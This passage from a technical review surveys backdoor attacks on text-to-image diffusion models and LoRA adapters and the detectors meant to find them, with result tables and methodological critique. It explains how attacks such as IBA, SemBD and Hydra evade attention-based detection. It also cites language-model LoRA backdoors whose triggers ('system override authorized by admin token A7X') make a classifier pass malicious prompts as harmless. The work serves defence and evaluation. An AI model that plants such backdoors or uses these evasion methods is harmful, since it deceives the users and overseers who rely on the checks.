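| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword | 41.7% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
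| Rickrolling, style changed | 91.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt replaced | 90.0% | 84.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 73.1% | 59.9% | 96.55% | 89.4% | 99.4% |

TokenScanner had a false positive rate of 10.95% (92 of the 840 clean LoRAs) and an AUROC of 96.0%. NaviT2I and GrainPS had higher false positive rates, 26.1% and 18.5%, even though they were tested with information that a user checking a new download would not have. Both are prompt detectors, so Liu and Zhang gave them a prompt containing the real trigger for each backdoored LoRA and a harmless prompt for each clean one.

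A scan took about 0.4 seconds for a LoRA that changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds if it also had to check the text encoder. These times exclude loading the model and preparing the cache. A sharing site could easily scan every upload, but an 11% false positive rate would leave it with many harmless LoRAs to examine. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile cut the false positive rate to 5.2% but also cut detection to 84.3%.

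The 80% result for VillanDiffusion is the weakest. The scan almost always ranked the trigger among the top five tokens, but the LoRA's overall score was too low. This may be because the large training set raised the scores of many tokens, making the top five stand out less.

Liu and Zhang also trained 120 clean LoRAs for each applicable attack, using the attack's training setup without the backdoor. TokenScanner flagged none of them, which is good evidence that it responds to the backdoors and not to some other feature of the training. The false alarms on public LoRAs probably reflect the greater variety of those LoRAs, including their activation words.

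Research on LoRAs for language models suggests choosing the reference set carefully. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 statistics from each adapter's weights and reported 100% accuracy across three model families, but the classifier needed labeled examples of poisoned adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a single weight statistic that separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but had an AUROC of 65% on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 (the rank determines how many independent directions an update can have) caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. TokenScanner's ratio should be less affected because it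 stays the same if all the scores double, but a defender would still want reference LoRAs similar to the ones being inspected.

### From a candidate word to a working trigger

For a trigger with several tokens, Liu and Zhang counted a hit if the scan returned any one of them. If the trigger were "latte coffee", finding "latte" would count. The 99.4% figure is therefore the rate at which the scan finds at least one token of a trigger, not the complete trigger.

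A partial hit still makes the search much smaller. If the trigger has two tokens and the defender knows one, about 98,000 pairs remain to be tried instead of 2.4 billion. If both tokens are in the top five, only 20 ordered pairs of different tokens remain. Liu and Zhang also found that most fragments of a trigger could activate the backdoor by themselves.

The defender then has to generate pictures from the candidate words and decide whether each word triggers a backdoor or an advertised feature. If a LoRA for watercolor landscapes responds strongly to "sks" and produces watercolors, the word is probably harmless. If it produces a celebrity's face, the word is suspicious. This step relies on the uploader describing the LoRA's purpose honestly.

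### Neighboring tokens that also activate the backdoor

The top candidates often include words that are not part of the trigger. If the trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may also score highly. This follows from the derivation, since a token whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the trigger's gets nearly the same response. Liu and Zhang found that most of these similar words also activated the backdoor.

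This spread gives the defender several words that work, but it can also weaken the ratio TokenScanner relies on. In tests on two newer models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, the PoisonLoRA trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighboring tokens. When hundreds of tokens score about equally, the top five account for only about a quarter of the top 20's total, as they would if nothing stood out, so detection got worse with the default setting. It returned to 100% when Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000, but a defender who didn't know the trigger would have no obvious reason to choose those numbers. The other three triggers in these tests caused no problems.

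How far a trigger spreads also depends on how the attacker planted it. Chew and colleagues disabled a Textual Inversion trigger with a single misspelling, perhaps because that attack changes only one learned vector in the text encoder.

Lelle studied the same question in language-model LoRAs trained to recognize malicious prompts. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, made the model classify a malicious prompt as harmless. References to other RFCs worked 96% of the time, but similar references to other kinds of standards worked only 17%. On a different base model, the backdoor responded to almost any prefix beginning with "per". Another trigger, built from the ordinary words "system override authorized by admin token A7X", did not depend on any single token. A defender who guesses related phrases therefore can't predict which part of the trigger matters.

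### Distortion around the target

A poisoned text encoder can also mishandle ordinary prompts related to the backdoor's target. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied a Rickrolling backdoor whose target was a black-and-white style. Without any trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a color picture.

Their explanation starts with the shift that the attack causes in each prompt's vector, Δf(x) = f_backdoored(x) − f_clean(x). For a prompt that differs by δ from the target description x₀, the shift is approximately

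Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ

where J describes how quickly the shift changes around the target. The attacker trains the encoder to send triggered prompts to the target while keeping clean prompts in place. The target itself therefore moves little, but the space around it is distorted to make room, so J is large.

Chen and Zhu measured the shift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and poisoned vectors. They compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 neutral ones. The average shift for related prompts was 9.4 times as large as for neutral ones when the target was black and white, 3.2 times for a blurry style and 1.5 times for a dog. The black-and-white backdoor also made pictures match related prompts significantly less well. The dog backdoor had no significant effect on the match (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that it still badly affected a few dog prompts, but this evidence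 is weak because the worst 1% of related prompts did no worse than the worst 1% of unrelated ones.

These shifts might let a defender find the target before knowing the trigger. The defender would compare a downloaded encoder with the original CLIP on a long list of styles and objects and look for a region where the vectors have moved. Chen and Zhu knew the target in every test, however, so they did not show that such a search works. The dog result suggests that it would be harder for objects than for styles.

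The distortion also matters for repair. Chen and Zhu argue that making an encoder ignore the trigger, as T2IShield does, would leave the damage around the target in place. They recommend realigning the encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

### Searching for whole prompts

In *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) look for the words that bring out what a LoRA has learned, in order to reveal undisclosed content rather than to detect backdoors. Liu and Zhang describe the method as a search through repeated diffusion sampling and say it takes a lot of computation. For instance, at 14 seconds per picture, testing 1,000 candidates with four pictures each would take almost 16 hours, compared with a few seconds for TokenScanner.

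A newer method from a team that includes Sharma generates far fewer pictures. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, use the size of the LoRA's response to choose which prompts to test. For an input z,

‖ΔWz‖² = Σ_j σ_j² (v_j · z)²

where the v_j are the perpendicular input directions to which the LoRA responds and σ_j is the strength of each response. An evolutionary search repeatedly varies the prompts and favors those that line up best with the strongest directions. This stage generates no pictures.

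The method then generates pictures only for a shortlist of prompts, using the base model with and without the LoRA. It rejects prompts whose pictures become less consistent when the LoRA is added. It ranks the rest by how much the LoRA changes the pictures and how well the results from different prompts agree. A shortlist of 20 prompts, with four pictures per prompt from each version, would require 160 pictures and take about 37 minutes at the same speed.

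This method searches whole prompts, so it could find a phrase that a scan of single tokens would miss. But Qiu and colleagues designed it to find the LoRA's main concept rather than anything the training affected incidentally. Suppose a LoRA has strengths of 3 and 1 in two directions, with its advertised style along the first and a backdoor along the second. Prompts of unit length in these directions would score 9 and 1, so the search would favor the style. The method is therefore better suited to a LoRA whose main purpose is hidden than to one that hides a backdoor behind a genuine feature.

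STEDF, which Pan introduced with the STEBA attack, looks for signs of a backdoor instead of searching for its trigger words. It combines "enrichment", a pattern in the weights caused by abnormal gradient accumulation during the attack, with differences between denoising steps. Pan reports a detection rate of up to 99.8%. When Li and colleagues used STEDF to classify prompts in their tests of NDDL, its AUROC was between 96.6% and 99.4% on four attacks but 89.6% on STEBA. STEBA concentrates on the few denoising steps that matter most for planting a backdoor, which may leave less for STEDF to detect.

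STEDF's compute and memory use is harder to compare with TokenScanner's because Pan's 15-fold speedup and 82% memory saving apply to planting the backdoor, not detecting it. STEDF's use of denoising steps suggests that, unlike TokenScanner, it has to run the U-Net. A positive result from STEDF also would not give the defender a trigger to test or remove.

### Full models, rare triggers and triggers without a fixed word

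The vocabulary scan works on LoRAs because the file contains exactly what the uploader changed. With a full model, the defender has to know which clean base model the uploader started from and subtract its weights. If the uploader also retrained the model for legitimate reasons, the difference includes that training.

Liu and Zhang tried this subtraction in a version of TokenScanner that checks individual prompts. It scores each token in its actual context and flags a prompt if its highest token score exceeds that of 95% of clean prompts. This version needs a triggered prompt, so it does not solve the user's original problem, but it shows what the weights contain. The table gives AUROC for some of the 15 attack settings.

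| Attack | TokenScanner for prompts | NaviT2I | SET | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch | 100% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 17.5% |
| EvilEdit | 99.9% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| IBA | 99.9% | 75.2% | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| SemBD (trigger defined by meaning) | 99.9% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 91.6% |
| MasqLoRA, object | 94.8% | 80.6% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Average of all 15 settings | 99.3% | 86.8% | 79.5% | 64.3% |

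On average, it caught 95.9% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 3.65%, and took about a millisecond per prompt on an RTX 4090. Unlike the other detectors, it had the large advantage of comparing the model with its clean base. It did worst on MasqLoRA, catching only 69% and 76% of triggered prompts in the two settings. Both the clean and triggered MasqLoRA prompts contained the LoRA's legitimate activation word, which also produced a strong response.

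A vocabulary scan might miss the IBA and SemBD triggers despite the high scores on both attacks. A particular sentence structure triggers IBA, and no single token placed after "a photo of" has that structure. SemBD, the attack from *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edits the key and value matrices that TokenScanner reads. But the edit responds to a whole scene, so the words for its parts might each produce only a modest response. The defender would have to search over sentences to find either trigger, and Liu and Zhang did not test this.

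A trigger that appears in few training captions is also harder to find, because the scan depends on repetition. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training set, to make a language-model backdoor work every time. That number may not carry over to images, but it shows that a backdoor can be reliable even if its trigger is rare in the training data. Liu and Zhang trained their backdoored LoRAs with each attack's default settings, so the 96.55% detection rate does not cover an attacker who uses as few triggered captions as possible. PoisonLoRA's secret-keyword version requires no training because it edits the LoRA's weights directly. TokenScanner still detected all of those backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, presumably because the edit also had to make the weights respond to a particular token.

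## Attacks built to avoid attention-based detection

Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I appeared before T2IShield, when there was no attention-based detector to evade. IBA and SemBD were built to evade known detectors, using triggers and targets that keep the detectors' measurements close to normal. Hydra was built for a different purpose but also evades most of the same tests.

### IBA: a sentence structure as the trigger

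The four researchers who developed T2IShield and DAA also developed IBA. Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove two signs that a prompt contains a trigger: the images stay similar when the wording changes, and the words' attention maps become alike.

Using a sentence structure as the trigger removes the first regularity. In the main test, "His dog in the yard barked at the man" has the triggering structure. The model is also trained to treat similar sentences with a word added, removed or moved as clean, so a small edit disables the backdoor. UFID adds a phrase to a prompt and flags it if the picture stays the same, but with IBA the picture changes as it would for a clean prompt. When Zhang and colleagues left the similar sentences out of the training, UFID caught every triggered prompt. Including them cut UFID's detection rate to 14.5% and lowered attack success only from 100% to 97.5%.

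A test for a dominant token also has little to find, because the trigger is spread over several words.

To keep the maps from becoming alike, the team penalized differences between the attention of triggered and clean prompts during training. They first tried to use FTT's score as the penalty, but the training struggled to converge. They then compared the covariance matrices that CDA also uses. Their measure, the kernel maximum mean discrepancy, compares two whole groups of prompts. Its square is

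(average similarity within the clean group) + (average similarity within the triggered group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

The result is 1.0 if the averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and zero if the similarity between the groups is the same as the similarity within them.

An attack that gives clean and triggered prompts the same distribution of FTT scores is a serious problem for a defender, because no threshold can separate the two groups. If the attack only raised the scores, a new threshold might separate them again.

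The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged. The first row gives false alarms on an unmodified model.

| Attack | Attack success | FTT | CDA | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 96.8% | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| Rickrolling | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| BadT2I | 65.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| EvilEdit | 75.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
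| IBA | 97.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.75% |

All three detectors flagged IBA's triggered prompts less often than they flagged ordinary prompts on an unmodified model, so FTT's 3% does not show that it can detect the attack even slightly. UFID's 0.75% conflicts with the 14.5% in the paper's appendix for the same attack, but both are below the false alarm rate.

EvilEdit evaded detection almost as well as IBA, though it wasn't designed to, because it swaps only one object. IBA's result is more impressive because it replaces the whole image. FTT caught nearly all of its triggered prompts when IBA was trained without the attention penalty.

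However, the penalty uses attention maps averaged over all the denoising steps, as T2IShield does, so it does not control the changes between steps that DAA measures. That may be why DAA-S separated IBA prompts from benign ones so well in its developers' test (an AUROC of 97.5%). SET also did well, with an AUROC of 92.9%.

It is also unclear how well IBA evades detection even from averaged maps, because FTT's AUROC on IBA was 94.1% in DAA's test but 40.9% when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for SET.

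### SemBD: a meaning as the trigger

SemBD's trigger is a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly" activates it, as do versions with "kitty" or "feline". The backdoored model then generates the target image, in this case an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports 100% attack success on 100 paraphrases that were not in the training set. Across five trigger-target pairs, success averaged 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL.

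Paraphrases work because the text encoder gives them similar vectors. If the vectors of two prompts differ by at most ε, the paper shows that their keys differ by at most

ε · ‖W_K‖

where W_K is the matrix that turns text vectors into keys. If ε is 0.1 and the matrix has a norm of 5, the keys differ by at most 0.5. The same argument applies to the values.

This bound compares the prompts position by position, so it may be loose when a paraphrase puts "butterfly" first and "cat" last. The experiment is better evidence, since the test paraphrases ranged from 0.65 to 0.94 in CLIP similarity to the training prompts.

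Token-by-token tests fail because the backdoor usually activates only when the prompt describes the whole scene. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it produced the target for only 3% of prompts without the butterfly, 7% without the cat, 14.5% without the chase and 17.8% without the yard, so masking any one of these elements has a large effect. Suppose NaviT2I measures effects of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for the four words. Its score is the largest value divided by the average of the lower ones, 5.1/4.9 ≈ 1.04. A clean prompt with four equally important words would score about the same.

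SemBD evades attention tests in another way, by editing the model so that the triggered prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as a description of the target, an astronaut on a horse. The cross-attention layers then process the prompt much like an ordinary request for that image. Because the target contains several objects, the tokens can keep distinct attention maps.

The table compares the normal attack with a version whose target is a single object. The accuracy figures are for the normal attack, tested on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

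| Detector | False alarms, unmodified model | SemBD prompts flagged | Accuracy | Flagged with a single-object target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 39.5% | 15.7% |
| FTT | 11.4% | 25.8% | 57.0% | 100% |
| CDA | 5.4% | 2.0% | 48.5% | 98.0% |

None of the detectors was much better than guessing. UFID was worse than guessing, and its accuracy implies that it flagged about 41% of clean prompts on the backdoored model, twice its detection rate. FTT was slightly better than guessing, but its detection rate ranged from 12% to 36% when the developers repeated the attack with six random seeds.

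The last column shows that the attack evades T2IShield mostly because its target contains multiple objects. With a single-object target, FTT and CDA caught almost every backdoored prompt, though their accuracies of 80.4% and 88.0% imply false positive rates of about 39% and 22%. IBA's targets were also scenes, and CDA caught 93.5% of IBA prompts when the target was a single object. Attacks that target one particular object or face are therefore easier to detect.

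The original SemBD evaluation did not include DAA. Liu and Zhang later tested DAA on SemBD, and DAA-S had an AUROC of 91.6%. As with IBA, changes in attention during denoising seem to reveal something that the averaged maps do not.

### Hydra: one concept at a time

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that several attackers modify one after another. The backdoors in such models tend to interfere with each other and spoil the images. Hydra is a method for planting many backdoors without this damage. Its attack success rate was still about 95% with eight attackers and 500 backdoors in one model.

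Each trigger affects one concept. In one example, placing the trigger before "sunglass" makes the model generate a sandwich. Training also pairs harmless prompts containing the trigger with normal images, which discourages the trigger from dominating every prompt. This violates T2IShield's assumption that a trigger suppresses the rest of the prompt. DAA does not need the maps to converge, but it needs the trigger to slow changes in the EOS token's attention. A trigger that redirects one word may slow them only slightly.

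The Hydra team ran the detectors with their default settings on prompts from three datasets. The table gives F1.

| Detector | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 8.2% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| CDA | 16.6% | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| DAA-I | 30.8% | 31.5% | 66.2% |
| DAA-S | 20.4% | 21.9% | 46.4% |

If half of the prompts were triggered, DAA-S's F1 of 20.4% means that it caught between 11% and 23% of the triggered LAION prompts, whatever its false positive rate. For FTT, the range is 4% to 9%. DAA-I's F1 on ImageNet is much higher, but flagging every prompt in such a test would give an F1 of 66.7%.

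These results show that detection is poor at the default settings, but they don't show that Hydra removes the signal. The paper does not report AUROC, so the scores may still separate the two groups at another threshold. DAA-S did much better on EvilEdit's object swaps in DAA's own test, where its developers had fitted the threshold partly on EvilEdit prompts.

Other attacks aim for stealth too. *BadBlocks* (2025) describes an add-on that limits existing attacks, including Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, to changing only some of the model's weights. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes an attack that combines synonyms with altered sentence structure. The attack also keeps each poisoned image consistent with its caption, so a person checking the training data is less likely to notice anything wrong.

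### DAA's test of an attack on its own signal

Wang and colleagues, who developed DAA, also considered an attacker who knows that DAA relies on the EOS token. They changed EvilEdit so that its edit to the cross-attention weights ignored the EOS token's vector, hoping this would leave the token's attention undisturbed.

| Attack | Attack success | FID | AUROC, DAA-I | AUROC, DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
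| EvilEdit | 80% | 18.82 | 78.55% | 85.95% |
| EvilEdit, adapted | 56% | 18.58 | 74.25% | 82.83% |

Attack success fell by 24 percentage points, while DAA-S's AUROC fell by only about three points. The team took this as a sign that attackers struggle to balance strength and stealth.

The adaptation seems to leave the attacker worse off. If scores followed normal distributions of equal width and the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, DAA-S would catch about 45% of the original attack's successful triggers and 38% of the adapted attack's. Under the same assumptions, about 44 out of 100 triggered prompts would produce the target undetected with the original attack, compared with about 35 with the adapted one.

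This result shows that this adaptation failed, but not that a good one would. The edit left only the EOS token's vector out of the calculation, but the padding vectors after it, which also depend on the whole prompt, remained. The edited weights process every token, so the EOS token's attention can still change. The attack also never measured DAA's score and tried to reduce it.

The drop in AUROC is hard to interpret too. The team calculated AUROC only on prompts that produced the target. This is reasonable for a defender, because a failed trigger does no harm, but the two figures therefore cover different prompts. If the adaptation mainly disabled the weakest triggers, the remaining ones could be the easiest to detect, which would hide part of the drop. DAA-S also scored 80.2% on the original EvilEdit in the main test, and the gap between that score and its score on the same attack in this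 test is larger than the drop after adaptation.

### Does stealth cost strength?

IBA is good evidence against a general trade-off. With IBA's attention penalty at its best setting, FTT's detection rate fell from almost 100% to almost zero, while attack success stayed close to 100%. The detection rate rose sharply in the first 60 rounds of training, as the model learned the backdoor, then fell gradually over the next 540. The attention maps therefore converged as a side effect of learning the backdoor, and further training could remove this effect. A much stronger penalty reduced both attack success and stealth, so the attacker cannot increase it indefinitely.

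SemBD also combined stealth with 100% attack success, and its FID on clean prompts was slightly better than the unmodified model's.

These attacks have other drawbacks for the attacker. Planting IBA took about 22 minutes, compared with less than a second for EvilEdit, and its trigger stops working if the user changes a word. IBA may also reduce image quality. Zhang and colleagues measured an FID of 20.8 for IBA, against 19.1 for the unmodified model, but in SemBD's evaluation the scores were 48.7 and 24.5, and IBA succeeded only 66.2% of the time. SemBD needs a target with several objects and sometimes activates when the prompt describes only part of the trigger scene. On Stable Diffusion XL, it produced the target for 37.8% of prompts that left out the cat.

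It is still unclear whether the trade-off holds for DAA. The experiment with EvilEdit found one, but it used a crude attack. The same team had already trained IBA against averaged attention maps and included it in DAA's tests, so they had a stronger method to build on. An attack trained similarly against the changes that DAA measures would be a much better test.

### Who designed the attack

Developers of a detector have little incentive to look hard for an attack that defeats it, and they may stop once an attempt fails. Developers of an attack want it to evade detection, and can choose the triggers, targets and detector settings that make it look stealthy. The T2IShield and DAA team has done both kinds of work. The attack they developed reduced T2IShield's detection rates to 3% or less, while the adaptive test in their DAA paper barely affected DAA.

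The table lists attacks that address a detector's own signal.

| Detector | Attack | Designed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | IBA | The same team, in a separate paper | FTT caught 3.0%, CDA 0.5% |
| T2IShield | SemBD | Another team | FTT caught 25.8%, CDA 2.0% |
| UFID | IBA | Another team | Caught 0.75% or 14.5% |
| UFID | SemBD | Another team | Caught 20.1% |
| NaviT2I | SemBD | Another team | Caught 12.0% |
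| DAA | Adapted EvilEdit | The same team, in the DAA paper | AUROC of DAA-S fell by 3 points |
| TNC-Detect | Backdoor with smoother noise predictions | The same team, in the same paper | Detection and image quality both got worse |

The pattern is similar for noise triggers, where *UIBDiffusion* and *TooBad* defeated inversion methods that had scored well in their developers' tests.

SET's result on IBA is encouraging, but IBA's training did not target the response to rescaling. Li and colleagues did not test NDDL on IBA, SemBD or Hydra, so its high scores come from attacks that did not target its signals.

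## Which defenses work without knowing the trigger or target, and what they cost

None of the defenses described so far needs the trigger or the target as an input. They need other things, some hard to get, such as prompts from earlier attacks, a clean copy of the base model, or a collection of models the defender trusts.

The table lists these requirements, with times given per prompt unless noted otherwise. Wang and colleagues measured the times for FTT, CDA, DAA and UFID on an RTX 4090, and the other times come from tests on various graphics cards.

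| Method | What it checks | Access | Attack examples | Clean data | Time or denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Prompt | White-box | For the threshold | 3,000 prompts | 3.18 s, 50 steps |
| CDA | Prompt | White-box | For training | 3,000 prompts | 3.21 s, 50 steps |
| DAA-I | Prompt | White-box | For the threshold and steps | Clean copies of the triggered prompts | 0.32 s, 5 steps |
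| DAA-S | Prompt | White-box | For the threshold and steps | Clean copies of the triggered prompts | 0.41 s, 6 steps |
| SET | Prompt | White-box | Only to justify settings | 1,000 prompts | 30 steps |
| NDDL | Prompt | White-box | None | A set of prompts | At least 30 steps |
| TNC-Detect | Prompt | Log of noise predictions | None | 500 prompts | 30 steps |
| NaviT2I | Prompt | White-box | None | A small set of prompts | 1.24 s, about 7 steps |
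| GrainPS | Prompt | White-box | None | 1,000 prompts | 11.8 s |
| UFID | Prompt | Black-box | None | 20 prompts | 47.22 s, 750 steps |
| BlackMirror | Prompt | Black-box | None for training | None | 25.5 s |
| TokenScanner for prompts | Prompt | White-box and clean base model | None | 1,000 prompts | 0.001 s |
| TokenScanner | LoRA | White-box and base model | None | 200 LoRAs | 0.4 to 3.4 s per LoRA |
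| Elijah | Model, noise triggers | White-box | Optional | Clean models | Up to 100 rounds of one step |
| TERD | Model, noise triggers | White-box | Optional | 5 to 100 models | 11 to 24 minutes per model |
| PureDiffusion | Model, noise triggers | White-box | The attack's formula or a test backdoor | Clean models | 40 s per model |
| Diff-Cleanse | Model, noise triggers | White-box | None | None | Up to 100 batches of pictures |

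### Not knowing the trigger, and not having seen an attack

FTT, CDA and DAA don't require a known trigger, but their developers fitted them on triggered prompts from other backdoors. T2IShield's accuracy figures assume that the defender knows the type of backdoor, which Zhai and colleagues call unrealistic. This objection applies more to the thresholds than to the measurements, because a defender can calculate an FTT or DAA score without seeing an attack, then set a new threshold from clean prompts.

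NDDL, TNC-Detect, NaviT2I, GrainPS, UFID and TokenScanner set their thresholds from clean data. SET also learns its boundary from clean prompts, but its developers justified its settings by how well they scored on attacks. BlackMirror uses a fixed threshold of 0.999, and small changes to it had large effects on the results for BadT2I, so a careful defender would want some triggered prompts to check it.

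A defender can write clean prompts or take them from a caption dataset, but clean LoRAs are harder to find. Liu and Zhang used 140 public LoRAs as references and trained another 60 because few public LoRAs alter only the text encoder. If some of the public ones contained undiscovered backdoors, they would raise the threshold and make TokenScanner miss more backdoors.

### Where the side-by-side tests disagree

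Five teams have run several of these detectors on the same prompts: Wang and colleagues for DAA, Zhai and colleagues for NaviT2I, Liu and Zhang for TokenScanner, Li and colleagues for SET, and a different Li and colleagues for NDDL. The table compares some of their AUROC results, with one column for each team's test.

| Detector | Attack | DAA | SET | NaviT2I | NDDL | TokenScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
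| FTT | Rickrolling | 100.0% | 99.9% | 95.4% | – | – |
| FTT | IBA | 94.1% | 40.9% | – | – | – |
| CDA | BadT2I | 50.3% | 99.8% | 62.1% | – | – |
| CDA | IBA | 81.5% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| UFID | VillanDiffusion | 99.4% | 99.9% | 95.7% | – | – |
| UFID | Rickrolling | 98.3% | 37.4% | 72.9% | 61.7% | – |
| UFID | BadT2I | 70.1% | 28.7% | 47.6% | 71.4% | – |
| DAA-S | BadT2I | 61.3% | 97.3% | – | – | 17.5% |
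| DAA-S | IBA | 97.5% | 78.3% | – | – | 82.7% |
| NaviT2I | Rickrolling | – | 99.9% | 99.9% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | – | 70.8% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 73.4% |
| SET | EvilEdit | – | 83.4% | – | – | 64.1% |

Some of these differences are far too large to be chance. CDA is useless against BadT2I in one test and nearly perfect in another.

Wang and colleagues excluded failed attacks by keeping a triggered prompt only if CLIP and BLIP, another model that links pictures and text, both judged the resulting picture closer to the target than to the prompt. Zhai and colleagues excluded failed attacks only for EvilEdit and the personalization backdoor. The other three teams report no such filter for their test prompts.

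A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share s of the triggered prompts work, the detector's AUROC on those is A, and the failures look just like clean prompts. The overall AUROC is then

sA + (1 − s) × 50%

NaviT2I's AUROC was 85.5% on EvilEdit prompts that successfully triggered the backdoor. When IBA's developers tested EvilEdit, 75.75% of prompts worked. At that success rate, NaviT2I's AUROC across all prompts would have been about 77%, which would close more than half the gap between 85.5% and the lower figures that the SET and TokenScanner teams measured (70.8% and 73.4%).

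The same formula rules out filtering as the reason for the IBA results. Adding prompts that look clean pulls an AUROC toward 50% but cannot push it below that. Even if IBA worked only 66% of the time, FTT's AUROC would fall from 94.1% to about 79%, still far above 40.9%.

The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation for IBA. Wang and colleagues matched clean and triggered prompts closely, and their published example has the same words in both. The SET team took its prompts from MS-COCO captions and explains in the main text how it built triggered prompts for the other four attacks, but not for IBA. A comparison with random captions could mix the effect of the backdoor with the effects of prompt length and grammar.

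The EvilEdit prompts also differed between the two tests. Zhai and colleagues used the same subject in clean and triggered prompts, and the SET team did not. That should have made detection easier in the SET team's test, but NaviT2I did worse there, so filtering probably mattered more than whether the subjects matched.

The results for BadT2I disagree partly because the tests used different targets. In DAA's test, BadT2I swapped one object for another, such as a tiger for a zebra. In the NaviT2I and TokenScanner tests, it pasted a patch into the picture. The SET team grouped BadT2I with the attacks that work on any caption, which suggests that its test also used a patch. If so, the target cannot explain why, among the three patch tests, CDA scored 99.8% in one and 62.1% in another, or why DAA-S scored 97.3% in one and 17.5% in another.

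The UFID settings also differed. Wang and colleagues generated 15 variations of each prompt, while Zhai and colleagues counted four images per prompt. More images should give a steadier estimate of how similar they are, which could help explain the drop from 98.3% to 72.9% on Rickrolling.

It would not explain UFID's 37.4%. In the same test, FTT had an AUROC of 99.9% on Rickrolling. In Zhai and colleagues' test, FTT scored 95.4% when Rickrolling replaced the whole prompt but 50.3% when it changed only the style, so the SET team's Rickrolling backdoor almost certainly replaced the whole prompt. That backdoor should have produced very similar images, which is what UFID looks for. The most likely explanation is a difference in how the SET team ran UFID, but the published details are not enough to confirm this.

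Some variation may come from the individual backdoors. Wang and colleagues tested two models per attack, and Zhai and colleagues named a single trigger for most settings. FTT's detection rate on SemBD varied threefold between random seeds, so a test of one or two models can easily give a result at either end of such a range.

Comparing detectors using scores from different papers is therefore unsafe. Results that several teams have reproduced deserve more trust, such as the findings that FTT detects Rickrolling when the attack replaces the whole prompt and that UFID detects VillanDiffusion's fixed images. DAA's two versions scored between 76.6% and 80.2% on EvilEdit in three tests, so EvilEdit's partial resistance to them looks real. No outside team has tested NDDL yet, and in the test where it did so well, T2IShield and NaviT2I also scored unusually high on EvilEdit.

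### When the ranking is backward

CDA's AUROC of 5.5% on IBA means that it separated the two groups very well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give 94.5%. Reversal would also raise UFID's AUROC on IBA in the same test from 13.7% to 86.3%, and DAA-S's on BadT2I from 17.5% to 82.5%. FTT's 40.9% on IBA would rise only to 59.1%, so there was little signal in either direction.

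A defender can't simply reverse the ranking, because the correct direction depends on the attack. CDA ranked IBA prompts correctly in DAA's test but backward in SET's.

A defender can flag scores that are unusual in either direction. Suppose CDA's clean and triggered scores followed normal distributions of equal width. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean prompts at the expected end would catch almost none of the IBA prompts in SET's test. Flagging 2.5% at each end would also affect 5% of clean prompts but would catch about 62% of the triggered ones. If the defender knew the right direction, flagging 5% at that end would catch about 73%, so not knowing it reduces detection modestly, by about 11 percentage points.

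This only helps if the backdoor causes the difference. The defender could check this by running the same two sets of prompts through an unmodified model. If the ranking stayed the same, the detector would be responding to the prompts' wording.

### Why a good ranking can catch nothing

In DAA's test on IBA, FTT had an AUROC of 94.1% but an F1 of only 0.71%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, that means it caught between four and seven of every 1,000 triggered prompts. Its threshold of 2.5 was set on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, which bring the attention maps much closer together than IBA does. Most IBA prompts scored lower than clean ones, but hardly any scored below 2.5.

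A threshold set using clean prompts would have done much better. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flagged the lowest-scoring 5% of clean prompts would have caught about 71% of the IBA prompts.

The threshold needs to be set by running clean prompts on the model being tested, though. Wang and colleagues set UFID's threshold at a similarity of 0.776, using 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB. On VillanDiffusion, UFID then had an AUROC of 99.4% but an F1 of only 65.7%, slightly below the score from flagging every prompt. BlackMirror later measured an average similarity of 0.817 for clean prompts on a VillanDiffusion model. If Wang and colleagues' models behaved similarly, an ordinary clean prompt would have exceeded the threshold.

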